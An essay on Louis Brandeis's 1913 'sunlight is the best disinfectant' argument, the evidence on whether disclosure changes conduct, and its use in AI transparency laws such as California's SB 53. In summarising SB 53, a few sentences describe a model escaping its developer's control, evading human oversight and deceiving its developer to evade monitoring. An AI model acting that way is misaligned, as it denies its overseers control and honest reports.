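# "Sunlight is the best disinfectant": Brandeis's publicity maxim and AI transparency

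## What Brandeis argued in 1913

The American saying "Sunlight is the best disinfectant" means that people who hold power behave better when others can see what they are doing. People use it to argue for open meetings, public records and company accounts, and lately for making the developers of artificial intelligence (AI) publish what they know about their models. The saying goes back to Louis Brandeis, a Boston lawyer whom President Woodrow Wilson appointed to the US Supreme Court in 1916. Brandeis's *What Publicity Can Do*, published in *Harper's Weekly* on 20 December 1913, had a fairly narrow subject, the fees that bankers took for selling shares and bonds. Brandeis wanted a law that would force bankers to print those fees where buyers would see them. By "publicity" he meant making the facts about a business public, which is now usually called disclosure or transparency.

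The article was part of a campaign against the "Money Trust", the popular name for a small circle of New York bankers, led by J. P. Morgan, who controlled much of the country's credit. In 1912 the House of Representatives set up a subcommittee to investigate them. The Pujo Committee, named after the Louisiana congressman Arsène Pujo, reported in February 1913 that men from a few allied banks held 341 directorships in 112 corporations, whose combined resources exceeded $22 billion. Brandeis used the committee's evidence in a series for *Harper's Weekly*, which was published as a book, *Other People's Money and How the Bankers Use It*, in March 1914. The December article is its fifth chapter.

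### The wording and where it came from

Brandeis began by saying that people rightly praise publicity as a remedy for social and industrial diseases. He then wrote the famous line that "Sunlight is said to be the best of disinfectants" and electric light "the most efficient policeman". With the words "is said to be", Brandeis was repeating a commonplace of household hygiene that he expected his readers to recognise. Bapopik (2004), in *"Sunlight is the best disinfectant" (1903)*, a post to a linguists' mailing list, reproduced a May 1903 *Washington Post* advertisement for a medical handbook that already called sunlight the best disinfectant of all.

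People who quote the line now mostly drop Brandeis's hedge, "said to be". Monterey County Weekly credits him with the metaphor "that sunlight is the best disinfectant", and The Regulatory Review's *The Changing Meaning of Transparency* replaces the hedge with an ellipsis. In 2004, Bapopik counted 1,620 web hits for the short modern form and 67 for "the best of disinfectants". The short form is a flat claim about what openness does, whereas Brandeis used the 1913 sentence as an opening flourish before making his argument.

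Brandeis had used the image more than twenty years earlier, in a February 1891 letter to his fiancée, Alice Goldmark, about people who shield wrongdoers and let them pass for honest men. If daylight fell on men's actions, he wrote, "it would purify them as the sun disinfects". He had just published the law review article "The Right to Privacy" with his former partner Samuel Warren. According to Coyle (2017), in *Sunlight and Shadows*, he wanted to write a companion piece, "The Duty of Publicity", but never did. He returned to the theme in speeches about corruption in Boston's city government. Berger (2009), in *Brandeis And The History Of Transparency*, quotes one from April 1903, in which Brandeis said that citizens were indifferent because they were "ignorant of the facts". He argued that knowledge would make them indignant, and that indignation would lead to "remedial action". His 1913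 argument was very nearly the same, with investors in place of citizens.

Other writers used the same image. The Nevada Press Association, crediting the scholar Alasdair Roberts, holds that Brandeis took it from James Bryce's *The American Commonwealth*, an 1888 study of American politics. The dates allow this, but newspaper advertisements also mentioned sunlight and germs, so he probably didn't need any one source. Woodrow Wilson's *Let There Be Light*, a chapter of his book *The New Freedom* (1913), describes the American people dragging "sick things into the open air and into the light of the sun". Wilson made a larger claim than Brandeis, that publicity came "very near being the cure-all" for political and economic ills of this kind. Brandeis borrowed Wilson's slogan and named the "New Freedom" as the goal of the fight against the Money Trust, but he limited his own claim about publicity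 to one charge and one class of buyer.

### How disclosure would bring the fees down

In *Other People's Money*, Brandeis gave examples of what he considered huge underwriting commissions, the fees companies pay bankers for selling their new shares or bonds to investors. When the Interboro Railway raised $170 million in bonds, J. P. Morgan & Co. took 3 per cent, or $5.1 million, mostly for arranging for other firms to underwrite and sell them. Well-established manufacturers often paid between 7½ and 10 per cent of the cash they raised on preferred stock, which receives dividends before common stock. Brandeis could not give a total because he did not know the average rate. He did know that Morgan's firm had marketed $1.95 billion of securities for interstate corporations between 1902 and 1912, and that every percentage point on that sum came to $19.5 million.

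Companies paid the commission, and Brandeis thought they could hardly refuse because bankers sat on their boards and combined with one another to suppress competition. Investors bore most of the cost in the end, and the majority of them were small savers whom no banker controlled. They put up with it partly because bankers controlled access to nearly all the investments that people recognised as safe, and partly because they did not know how much of their money went to the middleman. Brandeis suggested that if investors knew, they would refuse to buy, in "a strike of capital", and bankers' pay would then "adjust itself automatically to what is fair and reasonable".

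This reasoning has four steps. The banker publishes his commission; the investor sees the figure; the investor uses it to turn down an overpriced issue; and the banker, short of buyers, lowers his charge. Brandeis said that the law should not fix bankers' profits, except incidentally for railroads and public utilities, and should not stop investors from making bad bargains. This type of rule is called a disclosure mandate. It requires a company to publish or report facts but does not regulate the rest of its conduct. Congress applied the idea to new securities in the Securities Act of 1933.

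Brandeis thought publicity was a more promising remedy for high commissions than the one the Pujo Committee proposed. The committee wanted federal regulators to supervise railroad securities and ensure that companies sold them through competitive bidding or under other rules against collusion. But that plan covered only railroads, while a duty to publish commissions would also cover other corporations, which had listed more than $4.5 billion of new securities on the New York Stock Exchange in five years.

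Brandeis also argued that disclosing a high commission would warn buyers about the quality of the investment as well as its price. A banker who underwrites an issue takes the risk that it will not sell, so he charges more for a weak security than for a strong one. Small investors rely on the same banker for advice about quality, but the weaker the security, the more reason he has to persuade them to buy it.

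Brandeis cited London as evidence that investors would strike. In the spring of 1913, underwriting syndicates there offered nine issues worth a total of $135,840,000, and on average the public took only about 10 per cent, although the interest rates were generous. According to the London *Daily Mail*, investors preferred to wait because they believed that the underwriters, with their commissions in hand, could afford to resell below the issue price.

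This episode is a weak test of disclosure. Brandeis pointed to no new rule that had revealed the commissions, so the episode cannot show what such a rule does. The nine issues came in a short period when money was "tight" by his own account, so they might have failed for other reasons, and the explanation he relied on came from one newspaper. He also did not report that commissions fell afterwards, which he needed to show to support his argument. If the public took a tenth, the underwriters presumably had to keep most of the rest, which is awkward for Brandeis because their commission paid them to carry exactly that risk.

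Brandeis had already had trouble in Boston getting people to act on what they knew. In December 1903 he spoke against James Michael Curley, a local politician who, he said, had been convicted of conspiring to defraud the federal government. Curley won re-election anyway. The reformers' Good Government Association endorsed nine candidates that year. Four lost, and Coyle records that Brandeis responded by planning more publicity for the next time. An investor is better placed to act than a voter, since he can decline to buy on his own and keep his money. But if bankers controlled nearly all the safe investments, a saver who learned their commission might still have had no better place to invest.

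### The Excelsior notice

Brandeis drafted a sample of the notice he had in mind, taking the idea from a real case. A member of a leading banking house had defended a commission on a manufacturer's preferred stock of $250,000 in cash plus a third of the common stock (about $2 million). The banker conceded that this would have been too much if his firm had kept it all, but said that fifty-seven participants had to have a share. One of them, the president of a local bank, got $10,000 of stock so that he would not shrug his shoulders when somebody asked him about the company.

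In the specimen, a fictional firm called A. B. & Co. advertises shares in the fictional Excelsior Manufacturing Company, an Illinois machinery business with $5 million of preferred stock and $5 million of common. The bankers mention their "large clientele of confiding customers". The owners of the business will receive $95 in cash for each preferred share, and the public will pay $100.75. The bankers put their own cash profit at "a little over $5.00 per share", or "say, $250,000" in total. They will also receive a bonus of $1.5 million in common stock, and they list five other firms that will divide the cash and the stock with them.

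The gap between the two prices is $5.75 a share. The notice's totals imply a face value of $100, so $5 million of preferred stock is 50,000 shares and the cash commission would be $287,500, which "say, $250,000" rounds down by $37,500. The bonus of common stock is much larger. At face value, it adds $30 for every preferred share sold, bringing the bankers' take to nearly $36 on a share that costs the buyer $100.75. Common stock in a new company might sell for much less than face value, so the real figure could be a good deal lower. A buyer who saw only the price would not know about the commission or the bonus.

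In the magazine, Brandeis set the bonus at $1,000,000 and listed four other firms. The book's figure is closer to the one-third share that the real bankers took. In both versions he concluded that if such notices were common, bankers would ordinarily take only reasonable pay.

### The conditions he attached

Brandeis spent much of the article on how disclosure can fail. It "must be a disclosure to the investor", he wrote, so the facts had to appear "in good, large type in every notice, circular, letter and advertisement" inviting people to buy. Filing a statement with the federal Commissioner of Corporations, or with a score of other officials, would not be enough, and neither would filing one with the stock exchange, as the Pujo Committee's bill proposed.

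Brandeis drew a comparison with the federal Pure Food Law, which required manufacturers to disclose ingredients. The law guaranteed neither quality nor price, but it helped buyers judge quality because the ingredients were listed on the product's label. Brandeis thought that merely requiring manufacturers to file the list with a government department would have been close to useless, as would disclosing a commission only to officials.

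A British act had for some years required company promoters to make a somewhat similar disclosure. Brandeis judged that it had largely failed because the statement was filed only with a public official and the investor could waive the requirement. Promoters could therefore ask investors to waive it. Brandeis wanted disclosure to be required in every case, whether or not a particular investor cared, because the whole public had an interest in ending excessive charges. Parliament had by then dealt with the waiver.

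In the article, Brandeis offered no figures for either law and no evidence that ingredient labels had improved food. The British act supports his argument only as an example of a disclosure law that, by his account, failed because it lacked the features he was asking for.

Brandeis would also have required a list of everyone taking part in the underwriting. "The investor should know whether his adviser is disinterested", he wrote, and without the list, a customer who asked the bank president with $10,000 of stock for an opinion would have had no way to tell. All these requirements put the facts in front of the buyer. Brandeis counted on self-interest to make investors refuse to buy, and on the need to sell to make bankers then lower their fees.

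### Publicity alongside other remedies

Brandeis thought breaking the Money Trust would take more than disclosure. He called the Pujo Committee's investigation, which had exposed who controlled what, "a necessary first step—and a long one—towards relief". Compulsory publication of bankers' commissions would follow as a "continuous remedial measure", aimed at one source of their power, their wealth. He wanted to stop every source, and he considered the main one to be their control over other people's money and businesses.

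Brandeis looked to legislation to counter that control. An interlocking directorate exists when one person sits on the boards of several companies. A banker who is also a railroad's director may, for instance, approve the price his own bank charges the railroad. Brandeis devoted two chapters to the problem in *Other People's Money*, the second titled "Serve One Master Only!" In a note above the December article, the editors of *Harper's Weekly* reminded readers that earlier instalments had covered the harm such directorates did to small investors and how legislation might prevent it.

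Even the article on publicity ends with a more drastic proposal than publicity. Brandeis accepted that the banker was a useful middleman for a stock issue like Excelsior's, though he charged too much. In many other cases a company could do without a banker, and Brandeis wanted to remove bankers from those transactions, both to save money and "to break up financial concentration".

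## Does disclosure change conduct? Evidence from finance, restaurants and advice

Congress came closest to enacting Brandeis's proposal in the Securities Act of 1933, four years after the stock market crash. Felix Frankfurter, a Harvard law professor and an old ally of Brandeis, recruited three younger lawyers to draft the bill, including James Landis, who had clerked for Brandeis at the Supreme Court. When President Franklin Roosevelt asked Congress for the law, he used the phrase "other people's money".

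The Act required companies selling new securities to the public to register them with the federal government and give buyers a prospectus describing the business, its accounts, its plans for the money and the underwriters' commission. The government can hold up an offering if the prospectus is incomplete or misleading, but it does not judge whether the price is fair or the investment sound. Congress also voided any agreement by a buyer to waive his rights under the Act, so promoters could not use waivers to escape it, as Brandeis had complained they did in Britain.

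American investors have therefore been able to look up the banker's commission for most of a century. Brandeis had predicted that bankers' pay would settle at a fair level once investors could see it.

### The seven per cent commission

Chen and Ritter (2000), in *The Seven Percent Solution*, studied the commissions companies paid on 3,203 initial public offerings (IPOs), in which a company first sells shares to the public. Each offering raised at least $20 million between 1985 and 1998. In 1985–87, 26 per cent of mid-sized offerings, those raising $20 million to $80 million, carried a commission of exactly 7 per cent, and the rest were spread above and below that rate. By 1995–98, 91 per cent of 1,111 mid-sized offerings carried exactly 7 per cent. Some of the exceptions were due only to rounding: on a $13.50 share, 7 per cent is 94.5 cents, and banks charged 94 or 95. After correcting for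 such cases, Chen and Ritter put the figure at 96 per cent or more. The average commission hardly changed over the period.

Chen and Ritter thought that most companies raising more than $30 million were paying too much. A bank charging 7 per cent collects $1.4 million on a $20 million offering and $5.6 million on an $80 million one, although much of the work, such as writing the prospectus, costs about the same. Commissions in Australia and Japan were roughly half as high. Risky companies also paid no higher a rate than companies that were easy to value. Brandeis had expected a high commission to warn buyers of a weak security, but a uniform commission does not distinguish weak securities from strong ones.

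Chen and Ritter's preferred explanation is that banks keep their prices high without any secret agreement, because each expects rivals to respond to a price cut with their own, leaving them all poorer. One head of underwriting told the *Wall Street Journal* in 1997 that "we'd be cutting our own throats to compete on price". Banks must be able to see what their rivals charge for this to work, and Chen and Ritter point out that the prospectus shows them. If they are right, disclosing commissions in the prospectus, which was meant to lower them, may be helping to keep them high.

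Hansen (2002) disputed this in *Do Investment Banks Compete in IPOs?*, arguing that the 7 per cent contract could be an efficient innovation that adapted a standard underwriting deal to suit IPOs. He found no small group of banks dominating the market, and no apparent sign of cartel power or of excess profit from 7 per cent deals. Later work partly contradicts him. *Do Underwriters Compete in IPO Pricing?* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2016) summarises a study that found a pattern consistent with implicit collusion, including among the most reputable underwriters. Companies may still get some benefit from the fee. Busaba and Restrepo (2022), in *The "7% solution" and IPO (under)pricing*, found that a higher commission led banks to raise the offer price further above the middle of the range first announced, though it also increased underpricing, the gap between the offer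 price and the higher price at which the shares then trade.

The 7 per cent commission has lasted. Ritter (2025), in *Initial Public Offerings*, counted 1,075 offerings from 2001 to 2024 that raised between $30 million and $150 million in 2024 dollars, roughly the same size band after inflation. The commission was exactly 7 per cent in 94 per cent of them. That rate has also become more common among larger offerings, rising from about a third of them in 1997–98 to 47 per cent in 2001–24. Only very large offerings reliably get a lower rate. Facebook, for example, paid 1.1 per cent on its $16 billion offering in 2012. This fits Chen and Ritter's theory, since a very large deal is worth so much that a bank will risk a price war to win it.

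None of these studies compares published commissions with secret ones, so they can't show what banks would charge if the law let them hide the figure. They do show that a price many economists consider too high can persist through decades of publication. The banks publish the commission and the prospectus shows it to buyers, so the first two of Brandeis's four steps hold. The process stops at the third step, which requires somebody to act on the figure.

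The company negotiates the commission, but according to Chen and Ritter it cares mostly about other things, such as the bank's prestige and whether the bank's analysts will write about its shares. The investor has even less reason to object. Banks usually price an IPO below what the shares will fetch in the market, and according to Ritter the average first-day gain was 18.9 per cent between 1980 and 2024. An investor who joined Brandeis's "strike of capital" would, on average, give up that gain. In Chen and Ritter's example of a $40 million offering, the commission is $2.8 million, while buyers gain $5.6 million if the shares rise 14 per cent on the first day.

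Publicity did seem to work in a neighbouring market. In 1994 two economists, William Christie and Paul Schultz, showed that dealers on the Nasdaq exchange were avoiding certain price quotes, which kept the gap between their buying and selling prices wide. The gap narrowed sharply once the finding became public, and in 1998 dealers paid $1.03 billion to settle a lawsuit. Chen and Ritter's paper also led to a lawsuit, against 27 banks, and to a Justice Department investigation, yet the 7 per cent commission survived. One difference may be that there was strong evidence of explicit collusion in the Nasdaq case, which is illegal, so the dealers had to worry about legal penalties as well as disappointed customers.

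### Hygiene grades in restaurant windows

Restaurants offer a better test because researchers could observe them before and after disclosure began. Los Angeles County had inspected restaurant kitchens for years. In November 1997 a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens on three consecutive evenings, and a month later the county voted to make restaurants display their inspection grade in the window from January 1998. The inspections went on as before, but passers-by could now see the result, much as Brandeis had wanted buyers to see the commission.

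Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), combined three sets of records: every restaurant inspection in the county from 1996 to 1998, quarterly revenue from sales-tax files, and hospital admissions across California. They estimated that the cards raised inspection scores by about 5 per cent. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not vary with its hygiene score. Afterwards, restaurants with an A took in about 5 per cent more than those with a B. Admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20 per cent.

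In some cities in the county that were slow to adopt the rule, restaurants received a card but could choose whether to show it. The effect on hygiene scores was only slightly different there than where display was mandatory. This might suggest that Brandeis was wrong to insist on compulsion, at least where an official supplies a standard card, but Jin and Leslie caution that owners may have expected display to become mandatory soon.

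The fall in hospital admissions made the study famous. Nearly thirty jurisdictions have adopted restaurant grades since it appeared. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) reports that people cited the illness finding in 61 per cent of the adoption debates it identified. Ho and colleagues had planned to use hospital admissions to measure their own grading trial in the Seattle area, but admissions varied so much that even a 20 per cent effect would have been hard to detect. They then re-examined the Los Angeles case to find out why the effect had been so visible there.

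They collected hospital records for 1983 to 2009 and reports of salmonella going back to 1964, and found that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had hit Southern California just before restaurant grading began. The outbreak peaked around 1994, and its main source appears to have been a single large egg ranch. Jin and Leslie's hospital data began in 1995, so it missed the rise in cases that preceded the fall. They also compared Los Angeles with the rest of the state, though the northern half had largely escaped the outbreak. In neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade restaurants, reported salmonella fell by 41 per cent in 1998, against 20 per cent in Los Angeles.

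Ho and colleagues then ran a placebo test. They applied Jin and Leslie's statistical model to the other Southern California counties, as if those had introduced grades in 1998, and got the same apparent effect. The model also used other digestive disorders, such as ulcers, as a second comparison. This relied on the assumption that these disorders followed the same trend as foodborne illness outside Los Angeles, but one was rising while the other fell. When Ho and colleagues allowed for separate trends and compared Los Angeles with its neighbours, the effect of grading disappeared.

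Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion in a reply in the same journal. They found that admissions in Los Angeles fell relative to central and Northern California, but not significantly relative to the rest of Southern California, and suggested that the benefits of grading might have spilled over into nearby counties. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, answered that the spillover would have had to cover ten counties at full strength within the first quarter of 1998, before inspectors had inspected most Los Angeles restaurants. The decline had also begun about three years before the first grade card was posted. This answer is convincing, and the 20 per cent figure is no longer good evidence that disclosure works.

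Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on inspection scores and revenue, and offer no reason to doubt them. So the first three steps seem to hold in Los Angeles: the county published the grades, diners saw them, and some diners switched to restaurants with better grades. The fourth step is harder to judge than it was in 2003. Jin and Leslie recognised that scores might have risen because inspectors became more lenient once a bad grade could drive customers away. They replied that fewer people were going to hospital, but without that evidence leniency is again a possible explanation. The Transparency Policy Project records that the share of restaurants with an A rose from 58 per cent to 83 per cent by 2003, which could mean cleaner kitchens, more lenient inspectors or both.

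Evidence from San Francisco suggests that diners respond to hygiene scores and that the form of the disclosure matters. In *Digitizing Disclosure*, researchers worked with the city and the review site Yelp to put the scores on restaurants' Yelp pages. Purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants fell by 12 per cent relative to the others. When the researchers added a warning to the pages of only the worst performers, intentions fell by another 9 per cent, and restaurants that had received one warning were less likely to receive a second. That last result suggests that restaurants changed their conduct, although it too depends on the inspectors' scores.

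Disclosure can also change conduct for the worse. A hospital can improve its published results by treating healthier people. A 2003 study cited by Ho and colleagues concluded that report cards on heart surgery had left society worse off because of how hospitals selected patients.

### Advisers who admit a conflict of interest

Brandeis also wanted customers to know when an adviser had a stake in the deal. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this kind of disclosure in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). They asked volunteers to guess the value of coins in a jar after a brief look from a distance. Each also received a suggestion from an adviser who could study the jar up close.

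The experimenters paid the guessers for accuracy. They paid some advisers for the guesser's accuracy too, and paid others more when the guess was high, which gave those advisers a reason to exaggerate. Only some of the guessers learned about this incentive. Advisers with the incentive exaggerated, and they exaggerated more when they knew that the guesser had been told. Guessers who knew about the incentive discounted the advice, but by less than the extra exaggeration. They ended up worse off than guessers who didn't know, while their advisers made more money.

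Cain and his colleagues offered two explanations. An adviser who expects to be discounted may inflate the figure to compensate. He may also feel freer to mislead someone who has been warned. In either case, the disclosure reached the right person, who adjusted for it too little, and the adviser's conduct got worse.

The coin-jar experiment differs from real financial advice because the participants had no reputations to protect and would not deal with each other again, whereas a real adviser can lose a customer for good. But real customers face the same difficulty as the guessers. A customer who knows that an adviser has a stake has reason to be suspicious, but he still doesn't know how far to correct the adviser's opinion.

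### When disclosure works

The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider think results like these are typical. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011), they argued that people meet far more disclosures than they could read, often don't understand the ones they read, and would often rather not decide at all. Legislators keep passing mandates anyway, because they cost the government little and offend few people. As Ho and colleagues recount, Ben-Shahar and Schneider called the approach a "spectacular failure" but once cited the Los Angeles grades as a successful simplification. They later became sceptical of the hospital finding.

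Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil had taken a more hopeful view in *Full Disclosure* (2007). They accept that many disclosure laws fail, but argue that the successful ones give people facts they can use in a choice they are already making, at the moment they make it. The discloser also notices when those choices change and has a reason to respond. Restaurant grades were their model case. Ho and colleagues' work removes the best evidence that the grades made anyone healthier, but the revenue figures still support the part of the theory about diners.

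The theory also explains much of the 7 per cent commission. A diner can choose between an A and a B on the same street, while a company comparing commissions for mid-sized IPOs finds the same number almost everywhere. Since few companies choose a bank by its commission, banks see little customer reaction to the disclosure. The coin-jar experiments fit Fung, Graham and Weil's theory less well. The disclosure came at the right moment and bore directly on the choice, but it still did harm. Good timing doesn't help much if people cannot work out how to use the information, or if the discloser can profit by adjusting to their suspicion.

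The sociologist Amitai Etzioni raised a different objection in *Is Transparency the Best Disinfectant?* (2010). He argued that disclosure cannot replace regulation, as advocates often suggest it can, because most people cannot process complicated information and need somebody reliable to do it for them. The Los Angeles restaurant grades support his argument. Diners could use a single letter because the county inspected the kitchens, about 75,000 times in 2003 according to the Transparency Policy Project. Such grades also depend on consistent inspection. An earlier study by Ho found that New York's inspectors differed so much from one another that the city's grades were unreliable.

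## How the maxim became a case for AI disclosure laws and model cards

Most of what the public knows about the leading AI models comes from the companies that train them, and a customer cannot tell from a few conversations whether a model would help someone build a weapon. Several groups have proposed laws that would require developers to publish more of what they know. Only some of these groups quote Brandeis, and they disagree about who should read the disclosures and act on them.

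### Investors as the readers

In *AI Isn't a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure* (2025), the economist Ilan Strauss and the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly quote Brandeis's lines about sunlight and electric light, and their proposal is close to what he wanted. They think the main risks of AI come from companies competing for profit and market share, not from a runaway superintelligence. So they want to use the reporting system that Congress built after the 1929 crash, beginning with the Securities Act. Under that system, listed companies report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) every quarter and every year, and usually within four business days of certain major events.

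Much of this reporting depends on whether a fact is "material", meaning a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Strauss and O'Reilly want the SEC to specify which AI events qualify, such as systemic model failures, major outages and significant changes to safety guardrails. Companies would report these events as they happened and their handling of AI risk once a year. Strauss and O'Reilly also want to reverse parts of a 2012 law, the JOBS Act, that made it easier to raise huge sums without public filings. When they wrote, OpenAI and Anthropic were both private and disclosed less about their finances than listed companies do. Anthropic has since begun to disclose more. Its securities filing of 2 November 2026 included its revenue, losses and spending commitments, as Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026).

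In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, a longer working paper, Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) examined more than 7,800 company filings about AI and found that about two-thirds were overwhelmingly positive and avoided bad news. Their model for a better rule is the SEC's 2023 requirement that companies report material cyberattacks within four business days. They judge that this requirement "seems to have worked" because reports are now prompter and easier to compare, and companies appear to be spending more on cybersecurity. Only the spending is relevant to Brandeis's fourth step, a change in the discloser's conduct, and they state that finding cautiously.

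An investor can refuse to buy shares, but mainly cares about harm that will cost the company money. If a model helped someone carry out an attack, lawsuits might eventually make the developer pay for some of the harm, but most of the victims wouldn't be shareholders. Strauss and O'Reilly accept that no disclosure regime will fix every AI risk.

### Disclosure as a first step

Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) proposes a similar law, though it does not quote Brandeis. The largest developers would have to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce severe risks, and a system card summarising the tests on each new model. Lying about compliance with the framework would be illegal. Anthropic suggested exempting smaller companies, perhaps those with annual revenue below about $100 million.

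Brandeis trusted buyers to take the place of regulators, whereas Anthropic preferred disclosure because nobody yet knew what the safety rules should be. Industry, governments and academics might need months or years to agree on standards, and testing methods went out of date within months, so rigid rules could require the wrong tests. Published documents would meanwhile help legislators decide whether to regulate further. A disclosure law would also stop developers from withdrawing disclosures that were then voluntary. Anthropic already published both kinds of document, so the proposal would have required little extra work from it and more from rivals that published less.

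California took a similar route after a stricter bill failed. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models, and asked three academic and policy leaders to advise the state. Disclosure already looked like common ground. In October the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), co-written by a policy analyst and a former OpenAI researcher, argued for it.

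*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the governor's advisers published in June, based much of its case for disclosure on industries that had hidden what they knew. Tobacco companies told the public that the science was uncertain while their own research confirmed that smoking was harmful. From 1966 cigarette packets had to warn that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". The warning was on the product, where Brandeis would have put it, but the companies had lobbied against anything stronger and went on disputing the evidence.

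Bommasani and colleagues concluded that disclosure is necessary for accountability but often not enough, and that independent parties have to check companies' claims. They recommended legal protection for outside researchers, because developers' terms of service often forbid safety testing, and testers risk bans or lawsuits. They also recommended protecting employees who report dangers. One of their senior advisers was Daniel Ho, whose work had overturned the hospital finding from Los Angeles.

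They also asked who could best use each fact. They concluded that disclosure should often go to the public, since citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to notice that a technology is doing harm. Unlike Brandeis's investors, who could hurt a banker's sales directly, these people have to persuade customers, legislators or courts to act, which adds a stage to his four steps.

### Model cards, system cards and frameworks

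Developers published documents about their models well before any law required it. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed that a released model should come with a page or two explaining what it was for, how it had performed and where people should not use it. They wanted test results broken down by groups of people, because a good average can hide poor results for a particular group. Their sample card, for a program that detects smiles in photographs, showed that when the program labelled a face as smiling, it was wrong much more often for older men than for other groups.

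Somebody building a photo app could use that fact to decide whether the program was good enough. Like the food label Brandeis admired, this kind of model card is short, comes with the product and helps with a particular choice.

Unlike a smile detector, a large language model can do many things, such as write software, give medical advice and explain chemistry. Developers began to publish system cards, much longer reports that concentrate on what could go wrong. OpenAI's 2023 system card for GPT-4 printed an early version's answers to dangerous requests beside those of the finished model. But OpenAI disclosed very little about how it had made GPT-4. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* that the company withheld the model's size, its hardware and how the training data was built from its technical report.

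A current system card also records what the developer concluded from its tests. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), Anthropic reported that it was treating the model as having reached the lower of its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which concerns non-novel weapons. Outsiders can learn little from this unless they know what the threshold is and what the company does when a model crosses it.

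A frontier AI framework supplies that information by describing the dangerous abilities a developer looks for, the level at which it considers them serious, and the precautions it will then take. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft have published similar documents. An outsider can read the framework alongside the system card and compare what the developer promised with what it says it did. But unless somebody else has tested the model, the outsider has to rely on the developer's own account of the results.

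### What California requires

Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The bill put the working group's recommendations into law, according to *What They Are Saying*, a release from Senator Scott Wiener's office. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the full text in a public database of AI laws.

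The statute covers frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. That total includes later fine-tuning. Most duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

SB 53 mainly addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines narrowly as the risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes biased hiring decisions, for example, however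 many people they affect.

A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework on its website and follow it. The framework has to cover ten subjects, including the developer's risk thresholds and precautions, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it uses third parties to assess risk. It must also cover models that the developer uses only internally, including the possibility that one of them will get around human oversight. The developer must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and explain the change within 30 days.

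Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new model. A smaller developer's report is close to a basic model card, with the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card that contains this information meets the requirement.

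Developers may redact what they need to in order to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original for five years. The statute also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and a large developer may not mislead people about whether it follows its framework. A statement is exempt if it was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances.

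Some of the most important information never reaches the public. A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. One example is a model that materially raises catastrophic risk by deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Large developers must also send the office summaries of their risk assessments for internally used models, normally every three months. The incident reports and risk summaries are exempt from California's public records law, though from 2027 the office will publish an anonymised annual summary of incidents.

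Brandeis's objection to filing facts only with officials applies less directly here, because an official who learns of a dangerous incident can alert other agencies, and publishing the details might help an attacker. But the statute does not empower the Office of Emergency Services to stop a developer from releasing or using a model, or to order any other remedy. If a confidential summary describes a serious danger, the public cannot respond to it either. Partnership on AI, in its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), objects more generally that new laws and voluntary commitments are moving disclosure "behind closed doors".

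Only the state attorney general can sue for a violation, and the penalty clause applies only to large developers. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is less than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for any company of that size. The law also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a substantial danger to the authorities. This protection may matter more than the fine, because without an insider's help the attorney general would often have no way of knowing that a published statement was false.

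SB 53 goes a little further than a pure disclosure mandate because a large developer must keep the promises in its framework. But the developer writes those promises itself, and Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the developer can drop one by publishing a new version. No independent party has to check the developer's work. Earlier proposals would have required third-party audits and a "kill switch" for certain AI systems, according to the law firm Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, but the final law includes neither. A developer must report how far outside evaluators were involved, but it could apparently comply by reporting that there were none.

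### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state has already opened registration for large developers. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that the law requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027 and is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026). Members of Congress have proposed a federal disclosure law, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act (Bloomberg Government, *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework*).

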